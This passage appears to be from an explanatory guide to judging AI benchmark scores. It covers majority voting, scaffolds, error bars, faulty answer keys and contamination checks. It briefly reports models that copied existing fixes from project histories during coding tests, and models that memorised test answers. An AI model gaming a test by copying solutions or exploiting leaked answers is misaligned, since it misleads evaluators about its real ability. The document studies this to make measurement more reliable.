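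Voting helps on questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, and it hurts where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. It can work especially well on the AIME mathematics competition, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If the wrong answers are spread over many numbers, the right one can win with 30% of the votes.

AIME was the subject of a public quarrel in February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI announced Grok 3 with 93.3% on that year's competition, a figure it labelled "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)" in xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025). The scores were as follows, according to Data Phoenix:

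| Model | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not in xAI's chart |

OpenAI's model beat both Groks when each had one attempt. Both Groks came out ahead if they got 64 attempts and o3-mini got one.

Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of cheating and wrote that o3-mini was better "in every eval", according to LatestLY (2025). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied, "We just used the same method you guys used." OpenAI had indeed published charts that mixed single attempts with majority votes. xAI had also labelled its 93.3% score correctly and included the single-attempt scores in its announcement, so the accusation of cheating is hard to sustain.

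But Data Phoenix pointed out that, in its chart, OpenAI had given the 64 attempts to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it with only one. xAI gave the extra attempts to the models it was promoting, so OpenAI was right that the comparison favoured Grok.

Power's wider claim that o3-mini was better on every test is more doubtful. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that the Grok 3 reasoning models outperformed o3-mini at high effort. It also said xAI had used a large but unspecified amount of computing power, so that comparison may have been uneven too.

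Another commentator, who posts as Teortaxes, thought that Grok looked good in the chart and that OpenAI's own single-attempt score deserved more scrutiny. A single high-effort attempt can involve a great deal of thinking and may use more computing power than several short ones. The pass@1 label gives the number of answers but not the amount of work that went into each.

xAI also gave Grok 3's score on GPQA, 84.6%, in the sentence after the AIME result, without stating the number of attempts. Hidden majority voting doesn't seem to be common on that test. Epoch AI considered the possibility when it compared eight models' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own and found no evidence of it.

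Voting is less useful for computer programs, because two correct programs rarely look the same. Anthropic produced a second Sonnet 4.5 score on SWE-bench Verified by having the model attempt each task several times. The company discarded attempts that broke the project's visible tests, then used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised the score from 77.2% to 82.0%, a gain of 24 tasks out of 500.

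Pass@k gives credit if any attempt succeeds, even if nobody could have told in advance which one would. Anthropic instead chose its answer without seeing the hidden tests, so a working system could achieve the 82.0%. But a customer without the scoring model couldn't get the same result.

Anthropic's footnote to the 77.2% score includes both "no test-time compute" and a thinking budget of 200,000 tokens. Thinking uses compute at test time, so Anthropic evidently meant that it hadn't used parallel attempts. Readers should look for terms such as "cons@64", "parallel" and "high compute", and then find out how the vendor chose the answer.

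Snorkel AI also reports a stricter figure, pass^3, which counts only tasks that a model solves on all three trials. It is useful for someone who needs a model to work every time. A model with an independent 60% chance of success on each trial of every task would score about 94% on pass@3 and about 22% on pass^3.

### Tools

A tool can do the part of a task that a model does badly. A model that can run programs doesn't have to do long arithmetic in text, and on AIME it can sometimes check every possible answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% on AIME 2025 without tools and 100% when it could run Python programs.

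Some of that gain may have come from a difference in thinking time rather than from Python. Anthropic disclosed that the model used 64,000 tokens of reasoning in the Python version but gave no figure for the version without tools.

OpenAI noted beside each test in its GPT-5.1 table whether the model had tools. GPQA Diamond and AIME are marked "no tools", and FrontierMath is marked "with Python tool". On GPQA Diamond, web access is the tool that matters most, because a model could use it to find the published questions and their answers. Tools and repeated submissions can also affect a Codeforces rating.

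### Scaffolds

Scaffolds can differ a good deal in the tools they give a model. SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming tasks, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors and a search tool. Anthropic used a simpler one for Sonnet 4.5, with only a command line and a tool for editing files.

Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. Older models showed similar effects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) lists GPT-4o at 23% with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because of contamination, as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding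 capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains. Contamination makes the scores poor evidence of current coding ability, but the differences still show how much a scaffold can change a score.

A model can look much weaker than it is when outsiders test it with an unsuitable scaffold. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with the Agentless scaffold, but Brand and Denain measured 33% with tools from SWE-Agent. They found that some models often failed to call these tools properly, and each failure counted as an unsolved task. They also noted that vendors optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others.

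Some of the gap between 57.6% and 33% may come from extra attempts, not only from different tools. Anthropic compares its method of discarding failed attempts to the one in Agentless, so DeepSeek's scaffold may have filtered several candidate fixes before submitting one.

An evaluator's test setup can lead it to underestimate many models at once. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. When it retested key models, their scores improved significantly, although the models hadn't changed. Epoch AI now leaves the earlier scores out of its default chart, but anyone who quotes an older copy will be quoting the lower numbers.

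### One set-up for all models or the best for each

An evaluator can respond to these differences by giving every model the same set-up. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, does this on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center chose a uniform set-up over the developers' own scaffolds "to ensure a fair comparison". The center uses Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers a command line and no specialised tools.

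The main argument for testing every model with the same set-up is that differences in score then come from the models and not from how much work each company put into its scaffold. Outsiders can also repeat the test more easily. Epoch AI warns that an evaluator who customises the scaffold for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark, which makes the models hard to compare.

But the same scaffold doesn't suit every model equally well. If only one vendor trained its model on a certain editing tool, a test that uses this tool favours that vendor's model. R1-0528's 33% was a poor guide to what the model could do, even though Epoch AI used the same set-up for other models. A very simple scaffold reduces this problem, since most vendors train their models to use a command line, but it may hold back a model that works best with more elaborate software.

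Testing each model with its best set-up measures how much it can do when someone has worked to get the most out of it. This matters to customers who will use the vendor's own product, and to anyone who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability. Epoch AI thinks that measuring the limits of current AI requires using leading products such as Claude Code. However, such results are harder to reproduce.

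GPT-6 Astra has two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. The lower score, from the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software, is the right one to compare with other models' scores on that software. The higher score, from settings OpenAI changed, is better evidence of what Astra can do.

Epoch AI publishes SWE-bench Verified results from its standard scaffold and, since February 2026, also from Claude Code and from Codex, OpenAI's programming product. The standard scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes an action and sees the output. It includes file editors in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's styles, so that neither company's models lack a familiar tool.

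Comparisons should state the scaffold's version, even when every model was tested with the same scaffold. For Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.5 with the Terminus 2 scaffold and took OpenAI's scores from a leaderboard that used the same version, but the Gemini scores came from Terminus 1. Anthropic disclosed this in the last line of its methodology notes.

A common scaffold also does not settle how much money or thinking time each model should get. Vals AI runs every model on the same scaffold, Mini-SWE-agent, and publishes the average cost per task alongside the score. In its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 came first with 97.0% at $1.29 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came second with 96.4% at 10 cents. Opus 5 solved three more tasks out of 500 and cost about 13 times as much. Claude Fable 5 cost $2.05 per task and came seventh.

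## Whether a difference between two scores means anything

Even when an evaluator tests two models the same way, one can score higher by luck. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, a difference of two questions out of 198. To judge a lead like this, a reader needs to know how much the scores vary by chance and how many answers in the key are wrong.

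### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly and gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average score is p. A right answer is 1 − p above that average, and a wrong answer is p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

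standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

On GPQA Diamond, the formula gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for a score of 85% and 1.5 points for a score of 95%. It also gives the 3.2 points that Inspect Evals reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 71.7%.

The formula for the standard error is much older than AI benchmarks, but vendors have mostly published scores without standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score is called a 95% confidence interval, because ranges calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. For a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond, the range is roughly 80% to 90%.

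The number of questions makes a large difference:

| Test | Questions | Standard error at 85% | Standard error at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 6.5 points | 4.0 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.6 points | 1.0 point |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 12,000 | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

A small lead on a large test can therefore be better evidence than a bigger lead on a small one. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, which is too large a lead to attribute to chance. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a programming test with 164 questions, but chance could explain that lead.

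Dreadnought also leads by 2.7 points on a test with 2,500 questions, but these are 250 mathematics problems, each given in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail in French too, so the translations add less information than new problems would. On real data from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for this overlap nearly doubled the standard error on that test, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. With the larger error, chance could explain this lead too.

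Vals AI tested a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPQA Diamond with thinking off and with thinking on. The model scored 81.6% without thinking and 76.5% with it, a difference of ten questions, although thinking would be expected to raise the score. It used about 6,300 tokens per question both times, so the setting may have changed very little. The standard error of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, is about 4 points. Chance could therefore easily produce a 5-point gap, though a mistake in the settings could also explain it.

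Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the simple formula gives error bars that are too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model gets all 198 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model would certainly get every similar question right. For 188 right answers, the formula's 95% range is 91.9% to 98.0%, while Wilson's interval, a common alternative for small samples, is 91.0% to 97.2%.

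Published error bars may also leave out variation from other sources, such as prompt wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to GPQA Diamond, a reported standard error of 1.5 points should be between 2.5 and 3.8. The problem is probably milder there, since the evaluator checks a letter against a key and doesn't need an AI judge.

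### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time, and the other comes from the choice of questions. The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are a small sample of the hard science questions that specialists could have written, and a model might have scored higher or lower on a different 198. Running the test several times and averaging the scores reduces the variance that comes from the model, but not the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

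Two models can both score about 95% but differ in how much rerunning the test reduces the uncertainty in their scores. If one model always gets the same ten questions wrong, its score is the same on every run, but it still has a standard error of about 1.5 points as an estimate of how the model would do on other questions of this kind. If the other model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, its score changes from run to run, and averaging many runs removes nearly all the uncertainty. Real models are somewhere in between.

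In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one run, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half. More runs can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, which would lower the standard error by about 42%.

Treating five runs of 198 questions as 990 separate questions is therefore a mistake. At a score of 95%, the formula would give a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 1.5. The correct method is to average the scores of the five answers to each question, then calculate the standard error from the 198 averages. Artificial Analysis must have averaged several runs too, since neither 96.3% nor 95.3% corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198. The standard errors of these two scores are probably a little below the values from the simple formula, but we can't tell by how much without the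 answers to each question.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the randomness. On a true-or-false test, a model that would get one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may now always get the first right and the second wrong. Repeated runs then give the same answers, but the differences between questions get larger. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variance that repeated runs can't reduce.

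Uncertainty about the choice of questions matters when a score is used to support a claim about questions outside the test. Vendors make such a claim when they present GPQA Diamond scores as evidence of scientific ability. Someone who only wants to know which model gets more of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions right can ignore this uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions, where the learner only needs to know the answers on the list.

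### Comparing two models question by question

If we treat the scores of Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, twice Astra's lead. But both models answered the same questions, which lets us compare them more precisely.

Suppose each model answers every question once, and Astra gets 191 right and Gemini 189. Most questions don't help show which is better, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. If the models disagree on six questions, Astra is right on four and Gemini on two. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.2 points instead of 2. Even so, a fair coin tossed six times splits at least as unevenly as four to two about 69% of the time.

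The best case for Astra would be that it got two questions right that Gemini got wrong, and they agreed on all the others. If the models were equally good, one of them would win both disagreements half the time, so this would be very weak evidence too. A result usually counts as statistically significant if equally good models would produce it less than 5% of the time. A model that loses no disagreements has to win at least six to meet that standard. So with one answer per question, a lead of fewer than six questions, or 3 percentage points, can't be statistically significant on GPQA Diamond by this test. If the models disagree more often, the lead has to be larger.

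Wang reached a similar threshold by comparing over a hundred thousand pairs of models on many tests. The standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single model's score. For a model scoring 95% on GPQA Diamond, this would be 1.5 points, so a lead would have to be about 3 points to mean anything.

Averaging several runs and pairing the questions work especially well together. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so pairing cancels much of the luck in the choice of questions. The remaining noise is mostly randomness in the models' answers, which averaging reduces. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 tasks, Wang estimates that the smallest meaningful difference between a typical pair of models is 11 points with neither method, 8 with pairing alone and 2 to 4 with both. Miller calculated that on a test with 198 questions, the difference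 a paired comparison would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points with one run per model to 7.5 with ten. These figures are for models that get about half the questions right. For models that score near 95%, the detectable difference is smaller because their scores vary less.

If the number of runs is fixed, the other remedy is a longer test. Miller found that reliably detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, under similar assumptions but with no randomness in the answers. GPQA Diamond has about a fifth as many.

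A paired comparison needs each model's result on each question, which vendors' announcements seldom include. Miller therefore asks vendors to publish the paired difference and its standard error whenever they compare models. Without these figures, a reasonable rule of thumb is that a lead of under 3 points between two models near 95% isn't evidence that one is better. Larger gaps can still be clear. In OpenAI's 2024 results, o1 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o scored 50.6%, a difference of 53 questions, or nearly six standard errors even when calculated without pairing.

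### The best of many results

The standard error applies to a score that someone decided to report before seeing it. When a vendor reports the best of several scores, that score tends to be too high, as with the private versions on Chatbot Arena. We can calculate by how much for GPQA Diamond.

Suppose a vendor tests ten variants of a model that would all get 85% of such questions right in the long run. Each measured score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top score would be about 3.9 points too high on average. The vendor would then announce a score of almost 89% for a model that is no better than the other nine. The expected inflation is 1.4 points with two variants and 6.4 points with a hundred.

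A company can inflate its score without intending to. An engineer might save a model at ten stages of training, run GPQA Diamond on each and keep the one that did best. Choosing the best of ten prompts or ten repeated runs has the same effect.

The inflation is probably smaller than 3.9 points, because all ten variants answer the same questions. Questions that happen to suit one variant probably suit the others too, and this shared luck doesn't affect which one scores highest. If the variants' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected inflation falls to about 2.8 points. The variants may also differ in ability, so some of the winner's lead may be real. Testing the chosen variant again would remove the part of the inflation that comes from lucky answers. Epoch AI's comparison of vendors' scores with its own could easily have missed an inflation of 1 or 2 points.

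Leaderboards have the same problem even if every vendor submits just one model, because the model in first place has probably had some luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues call this the leaderboard winner's curse in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They estimate it by repeatedly ranking the models on random samples of a benchmark's questions. Their corrections lowered the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction for the tied leaders was 0.90 points, which is larger than the 0.6-point gap (three tasks) between the top two models in Vals AI's 2026 ranking.

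### Faulty questions and the ceiling

Some test questions have the wrong answer in the key, or no right answer among the options. A model that can work out the right answer will still lose points on them unless it happens to choose the letter in the key.

The specialists who checked GPQA's full set of questions chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes they admitted making. The Diamond set should have far fewer faults because its filter was stricter, but a faulty question could still get through if the specialists made the same mistake as the writer.

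Suppose that 8% of the Diamond questions, about 16 of them, are invalid. A model that answered every valid question correctly would get 92% of the test right. If it matched the answer key on the invalid questions only by chance, one time in four, it would gain another 2 points, which would put the ceiling at 94%.

Astra's 96.3% is above this ceiling. To score that high, even a model that answered every valid question correctly would have to match the key on about nine of the 16 invalid ones, and the chance of doing so by guessing is under 1%. Vals AI has also measured scores above 94% for four models. At least one of the calculation's assumptions must be wrong.

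There may be fewer invalid questions. If a model matches the answer key on invalid questions only by chance, then even one that gets every valid question right can score 96.3% only if at most about 5% of the questions, or ten of them, are invalid.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for questions with a wrong answer key. On a normal question, stronger models choose the key's answer more often than weaker ones. If the key is wrong, this pattern tends to reverse, because stronger models more often choose the right answer instead. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted one curve on which very strong models always match the key and another on which they never do, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted the results better.

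Six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions that the researchers could analyse this way (3.6%) looked suspicious. They aren't necessarily faulty, because a valid question with a tempting wrong answer can produce the same pattern. Across all seven benchmarks in the study, a panel of AI models judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong, but the researchers didn't try to judge GPQA's answers because this takes specialist knowledge. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) also uses statistical warning signs, on nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the questions flagged for expert review were faulty.

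The method can also miss faults, because a question looks normal when strong models choose the key's wrong answer. This could well happen on GPQA Diamond, because errors in a key can be predictable. One GPQA physics question misuses a technical term and contains a wrong coefficient, but a physicist could still find the intended answer by ruling out options that break basic rules. A model could do the same, or could make the same common mistake as the question's writer.

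The weakest assumption in the calculation is probably that a model matches the key on invalid questions only by chance. At least one specialist agreed with the key on every Diamond question, so any remaining faults are likely to be ones where a knowledgeable person would make the same mistake or work out the intended answer. If 8% of the questions are invalid, a model that gets everything else right needs to match the key on only 54% of them to score 96.3%. Above about 94%, a higher score might then mean that a model is better at guessing what the writer had in mind rather than better at science.

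A third possibility is that the models have seen the answers, in which case faulty questions put no limit on their scores.

A new review by specialists could separate these explanations. They would solve every question without seeing the key, then settle any disagreements, to count the faulty questions. Researchers could then examine how the leading models answer those questions. If a model's working contains the writer's mistake, or eliminates the other options, the error was predictable. If the working leads to one answer but the model gives the different letter in the key, it may have memorised the key. Researchers could also correct each faulty question so that a different option becomes right. A model that still chooses the old option may have memorised it, since working out the answer should lead to the new one. New questions from the same kind of specialists would help too, because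 leaked answers would be useless on them.

### The error rate of FrontierMath

Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath is a reason to doubt that careful expert review finds nearly all of a test's faults. When Epoch AI introduced the test, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). By May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

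Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a test that expert mathematicians had written and checked, on 12 June 2026. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems, six times the original estimate. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

The faults may also have misled people about the models. In the October 2025 article, Epoch AI counted the problems that any model had solved in any run, which came to 57% of the total. It estimated that the models of the time would solve less than 70% even with many more attempts, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for them and another 10% faulty. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, faulty problems could account for most of the roughly 30% that Epoch AI expected to remain unsolved.

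We can't apply the 42% to GPQA Diamond. FrontierMath's problems are much harder to check, and its answers are often large integers or complicated expressions, so a small slip is enough to make the key wrong. A model also has almost no chance of matching a wrong FrontierMath answer by luck, but at least one chance in four on a four-option question, so an error in FrontierMath's key lowers the ceiling on scores by more than an error in GPQA Diamond's. Coding benchmarks can have high error rates too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

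### GPQA Diamond after saturation

Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models. In its final ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol 95.20% and Grok 4.6 94.70%, and the first 15 models are within 2.8 points of one another. The top model was a preview from February 2026, and none of the newer models that Vals AI tested by September beat it. GPT-5.2 and its successor GPT-5.4 both scored 91.67%. Astra scored 96.3%, so a better model could get only about seven more questions right, and some of those may be faulty.

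GPQA took longer to saturate than most tests. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, about two years after its release. He attributes its long life to the effort put into having experts check one another's questions. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) was using GPQA as its main example of a "clearly saturated" test.

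Burnham also argues that a saturated benchmark is still useful, because it shows that models can now do this kind of task. A score of 95% or 96% puts a new flagship model in the leading group but doesn't reliably rank it within that group. The test is more informative about small and cheap models, whose scores still differ widely. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, scored 77.5% in Vals AI's ranking, 28 questions behind the full GPT-5.4, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

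## Testing whether the model had seen the questions

A model can also get a high score because the questions were in its training data. The score alone doesn't show whether this happened, and most vendors keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually have to look for indirect signs.

### Four ways a test can leak

The most obvious leak, which everyone counts as contamination, is a copy of the test in the model's training text. Vendors collect much of that text from the web and public code, so a published test can get in unless they filter it out.

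A model can also learn a test's answers from text about the test. Codeforces contestants discuss solutions after a round, and the fix for a bug in public software stays in the code permanently. A model that has read a solution has an unfair advantage even if it never saw the question. It's less clear how to treat ordinary background reading, such as a software project's release notes, which a human expert might know too.

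Training on close imitations of test questions is the most disputed route. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that a fairly small model trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4 on several well-known tests. This is effectively contamination, because a reworded question is still the same question. But vendors can instead train models on thousands of new problems of the same type as those in a test, which is closer to a student practising with old exam papers. The score then fairly reflects how well the model handles that type of problem, though it may be a poor guide to anything else. Researchers often use the broader word "overfitting" when a model does better on a familiar test than on equivalent new questions, whatever the cause.

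A model can also find the answers during the test, through web access or a poorly isolated test environment. IQuest-Coder, for example, read existing fixes in the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions the same way. This counts as contamination, but it is the easiest kind to fix, because the evaluator can block the access and rerun the test.

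### Searching the training text

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three filters for keeping tests out of the training text. The first, meant for multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, removed any document that contained five or more exact copies of questions with their answers. The second, for longer test items, removed documents in which more than 40% of the sequences of 20 consecutive tokens overlapped with a test. The third searched for canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that test builders put in their files so that vendors can recognise and exclude them.

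Such filters can miss text in an unexpected form. For instance, a web page with a single GPQA question and its answer falls below the threshold of five. Anthropic found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by AI models had stayed in the training text despite its filters.

The company had noticed odd steps in some of the model's AIME answers. In one problem, Opus 4.5 had to work out a probability as a fraction and add the top and bottom numbers. It arrived at 27,903/32,768, then wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem.

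Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, though the reply doesn't prove it. The model first found 27,904, which is right, and then subtracted 1 by mistake. Without that mistake, the fraction simplifies to 109/128, and 109 + 128 is 237, so the model might have done the correct calculation without writing it down. Memorisation is still more likely, since the training text contained AIME questions and solutions.

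An embedding search can catch some reworded problems. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so two versions of a problem should have similar embeddings even if they share few phrases. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes using an embedding search to check that o1 had not seen the Codeforces problems it was tested on. But two different problems on the same topic can also have similar embeddings, so whoever runs the check has to choose a similarity threshold. OpenAI's description of the check gives no threshold and no count of near matches.

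Outsiders can't repeat either company's search because they can run such searches only for models with public training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two sets of short programming tasks. The study found a gap of 32 to 62.5% between models' performance on the tasks most similar to the training text and on those least similar. Some of that gap may be due to difficulty, because common tasks have more look-alikes in the training text and are often easier.

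### Problems from before and after the cut-off

A vendor stops collecting a model's training text on a cut-off date, so that text can't include problems written later. Codeforces is well suited to testing with these later problems because every contest has a date and new ones appear all the time.

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the engineer Horace He tested it on 20 of the easiest Codeforces problems. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Ten successes spread at random over the 20 problems would all fall on the old ones about once in 185,000 tries. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, then tried problems from different weeks of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, which fits the training-data cut-off of September 2021 that OpenAI had given. When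 they entered a problem's title, the model replied with a link to the contest it came from, although it had no web access.

OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on recent contests and reported a rating of 392, in the bottom 5% of contestants, so the leak doesn't mean that its published rating was inflated. The leak would have misled someone who tested the model on old problems.

OpenAI took the same precaution with o1, testing it on top-division contests from December 2023 and 2024. All were held after the cut-off dates for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers. Both dates matter because new problems can enter the training data at the later stage even if the pretraining text is old. When OpenAI tested a newer version of o3 on the 2024 informatics olympiad, it noted that this version had more recent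 training data, and it again checked the cut-off date and searched for the problems.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on 222 medium and hard problems from all the Codeforces contests between April and October 2025. The methodology sheet doesn't state the model's training cut-off, so the contest dates alone don't show that the problems were new to it. The other models in the comparison have their own cut-offs, so some may have seen problems that others had not.

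An outsider can look up the contest dates but has to rely on the vendor for the model's training cut-off. Once a model is released, a better method is to test it on contests held afterwards, which it can't have trained on unless it has been updated since. Several tests supply recent problems for this purpose, including LiveCodeBench and, for harder contest problems, LiveCodeBench Pro and LiveOIBench.

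A model may score lower on newer problems because they are harder, even if there was no contamination. Comparing several models with different training cut-offs helps to check this. If each model's score falls at its own cut-off date, difficulty can't be the explanation. Equal scores on old and new problems don't fully rule out contamination, because a new problem may closely resemble an old one.

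### New questions in the old style

Researchers can also write a new test with questions of the same kind and difficulty as an old one. The best-known example is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI modeled on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024) described GSM1k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

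People wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from AI. The researchers matched these to the existing test on the number of steps in a solution and the size of the answers. They also checked that people solved both sets at similar rates and could hardly tell them apart. They gave both tests to many models and compared the scores.

The largest drop on the new problems was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 points in the final one. Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. With two tests of this length and scores around 90%, the standard error of the difference is a little over 1 point, so a large drop would have been hard to miss.

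The models whose scores dropped most also tended to give a higher probability to the exact wording of the GSM8k questions, which suggests they had partly memorised it. The relationship was only moderate, so memorisation probably wasn't the whole cause. Training on imitations of the questions, or choosing between versions of a model by their GSM8k scores, would also lower scores on the new problems relative to GSM8k. Even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems.

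GSM1k is good evidence that a famous public test can leak without much effect on the best models' scores. But it covers easy arithmetic and models from 2024, so the same may not hold for graduate science questions in 2026.

A cheaper option is to alter the old questions. One GPQA question concerns two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the correct energy difference is 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. If we make both lifetimes a thousand times shorter, the uncertainty in energy rises to about 7 × 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, so a difference of 10⁻⁴ is too small to tell the states apart. We can then replace one of the wrong options with 10⁻². A model that works through the physics should choose 10⁻², while one that remembers the old answer may still choose 10⁻⁴.

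Gulati, Miranda and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), changing the variables and constants in 100 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian students. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 points lower on the altered ones. The other 18 models also did worse, ten of them by more than the margins of error could explain.

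The drop is too large for o1-preview's score on the originals to be a fair measure of its skill. But the drop could overstate how much the model memorised, because competition problems often use numbers that make the calculation work out neatly, and other numbers may be harder. Altering the problems also does little to detect a model that has learned a solution method from the original and can apply it to new numbers.

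### Asking the model to finish the question

A model that has memorised a question may be able to complete it from the first few lines. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They showed each model the first 60% of a problem's text and checked whether it produced the remaining 40% word for word.

Given only the first part of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed the text of 54.6% of the problems exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, completed 3.8%, so the missing text wasn't easy to guess. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the problems without seeing the rest of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a test that came out after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems, so it isn't just unusually good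 at guessing.

This finding helped explain why other researchers had seen Qwen models improve on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards, which should teach them nothing about mathematics. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards led to reliable improvement. The random rewards had probably helped the models recall answers they had memorised.

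The completion check works best on openly available models, since a vendor can train a commercial model to refuse to recite text. A model that can't reproduce a question's exact wording may still have memorized the solution.

Evaluators can also look for signs of memorisation in the answers. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automatic check for SWE-bench. Claude compares each of the model's fixes with the original human fix and estimates the probability that the model memorised it. Identical code and distinctive comments count as evidence, but similarities that any competent programmer would produce do not. The method depends on Claude's judgement and could miss a memorised fix that the model had rewritten in its own style.

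### Private test sets

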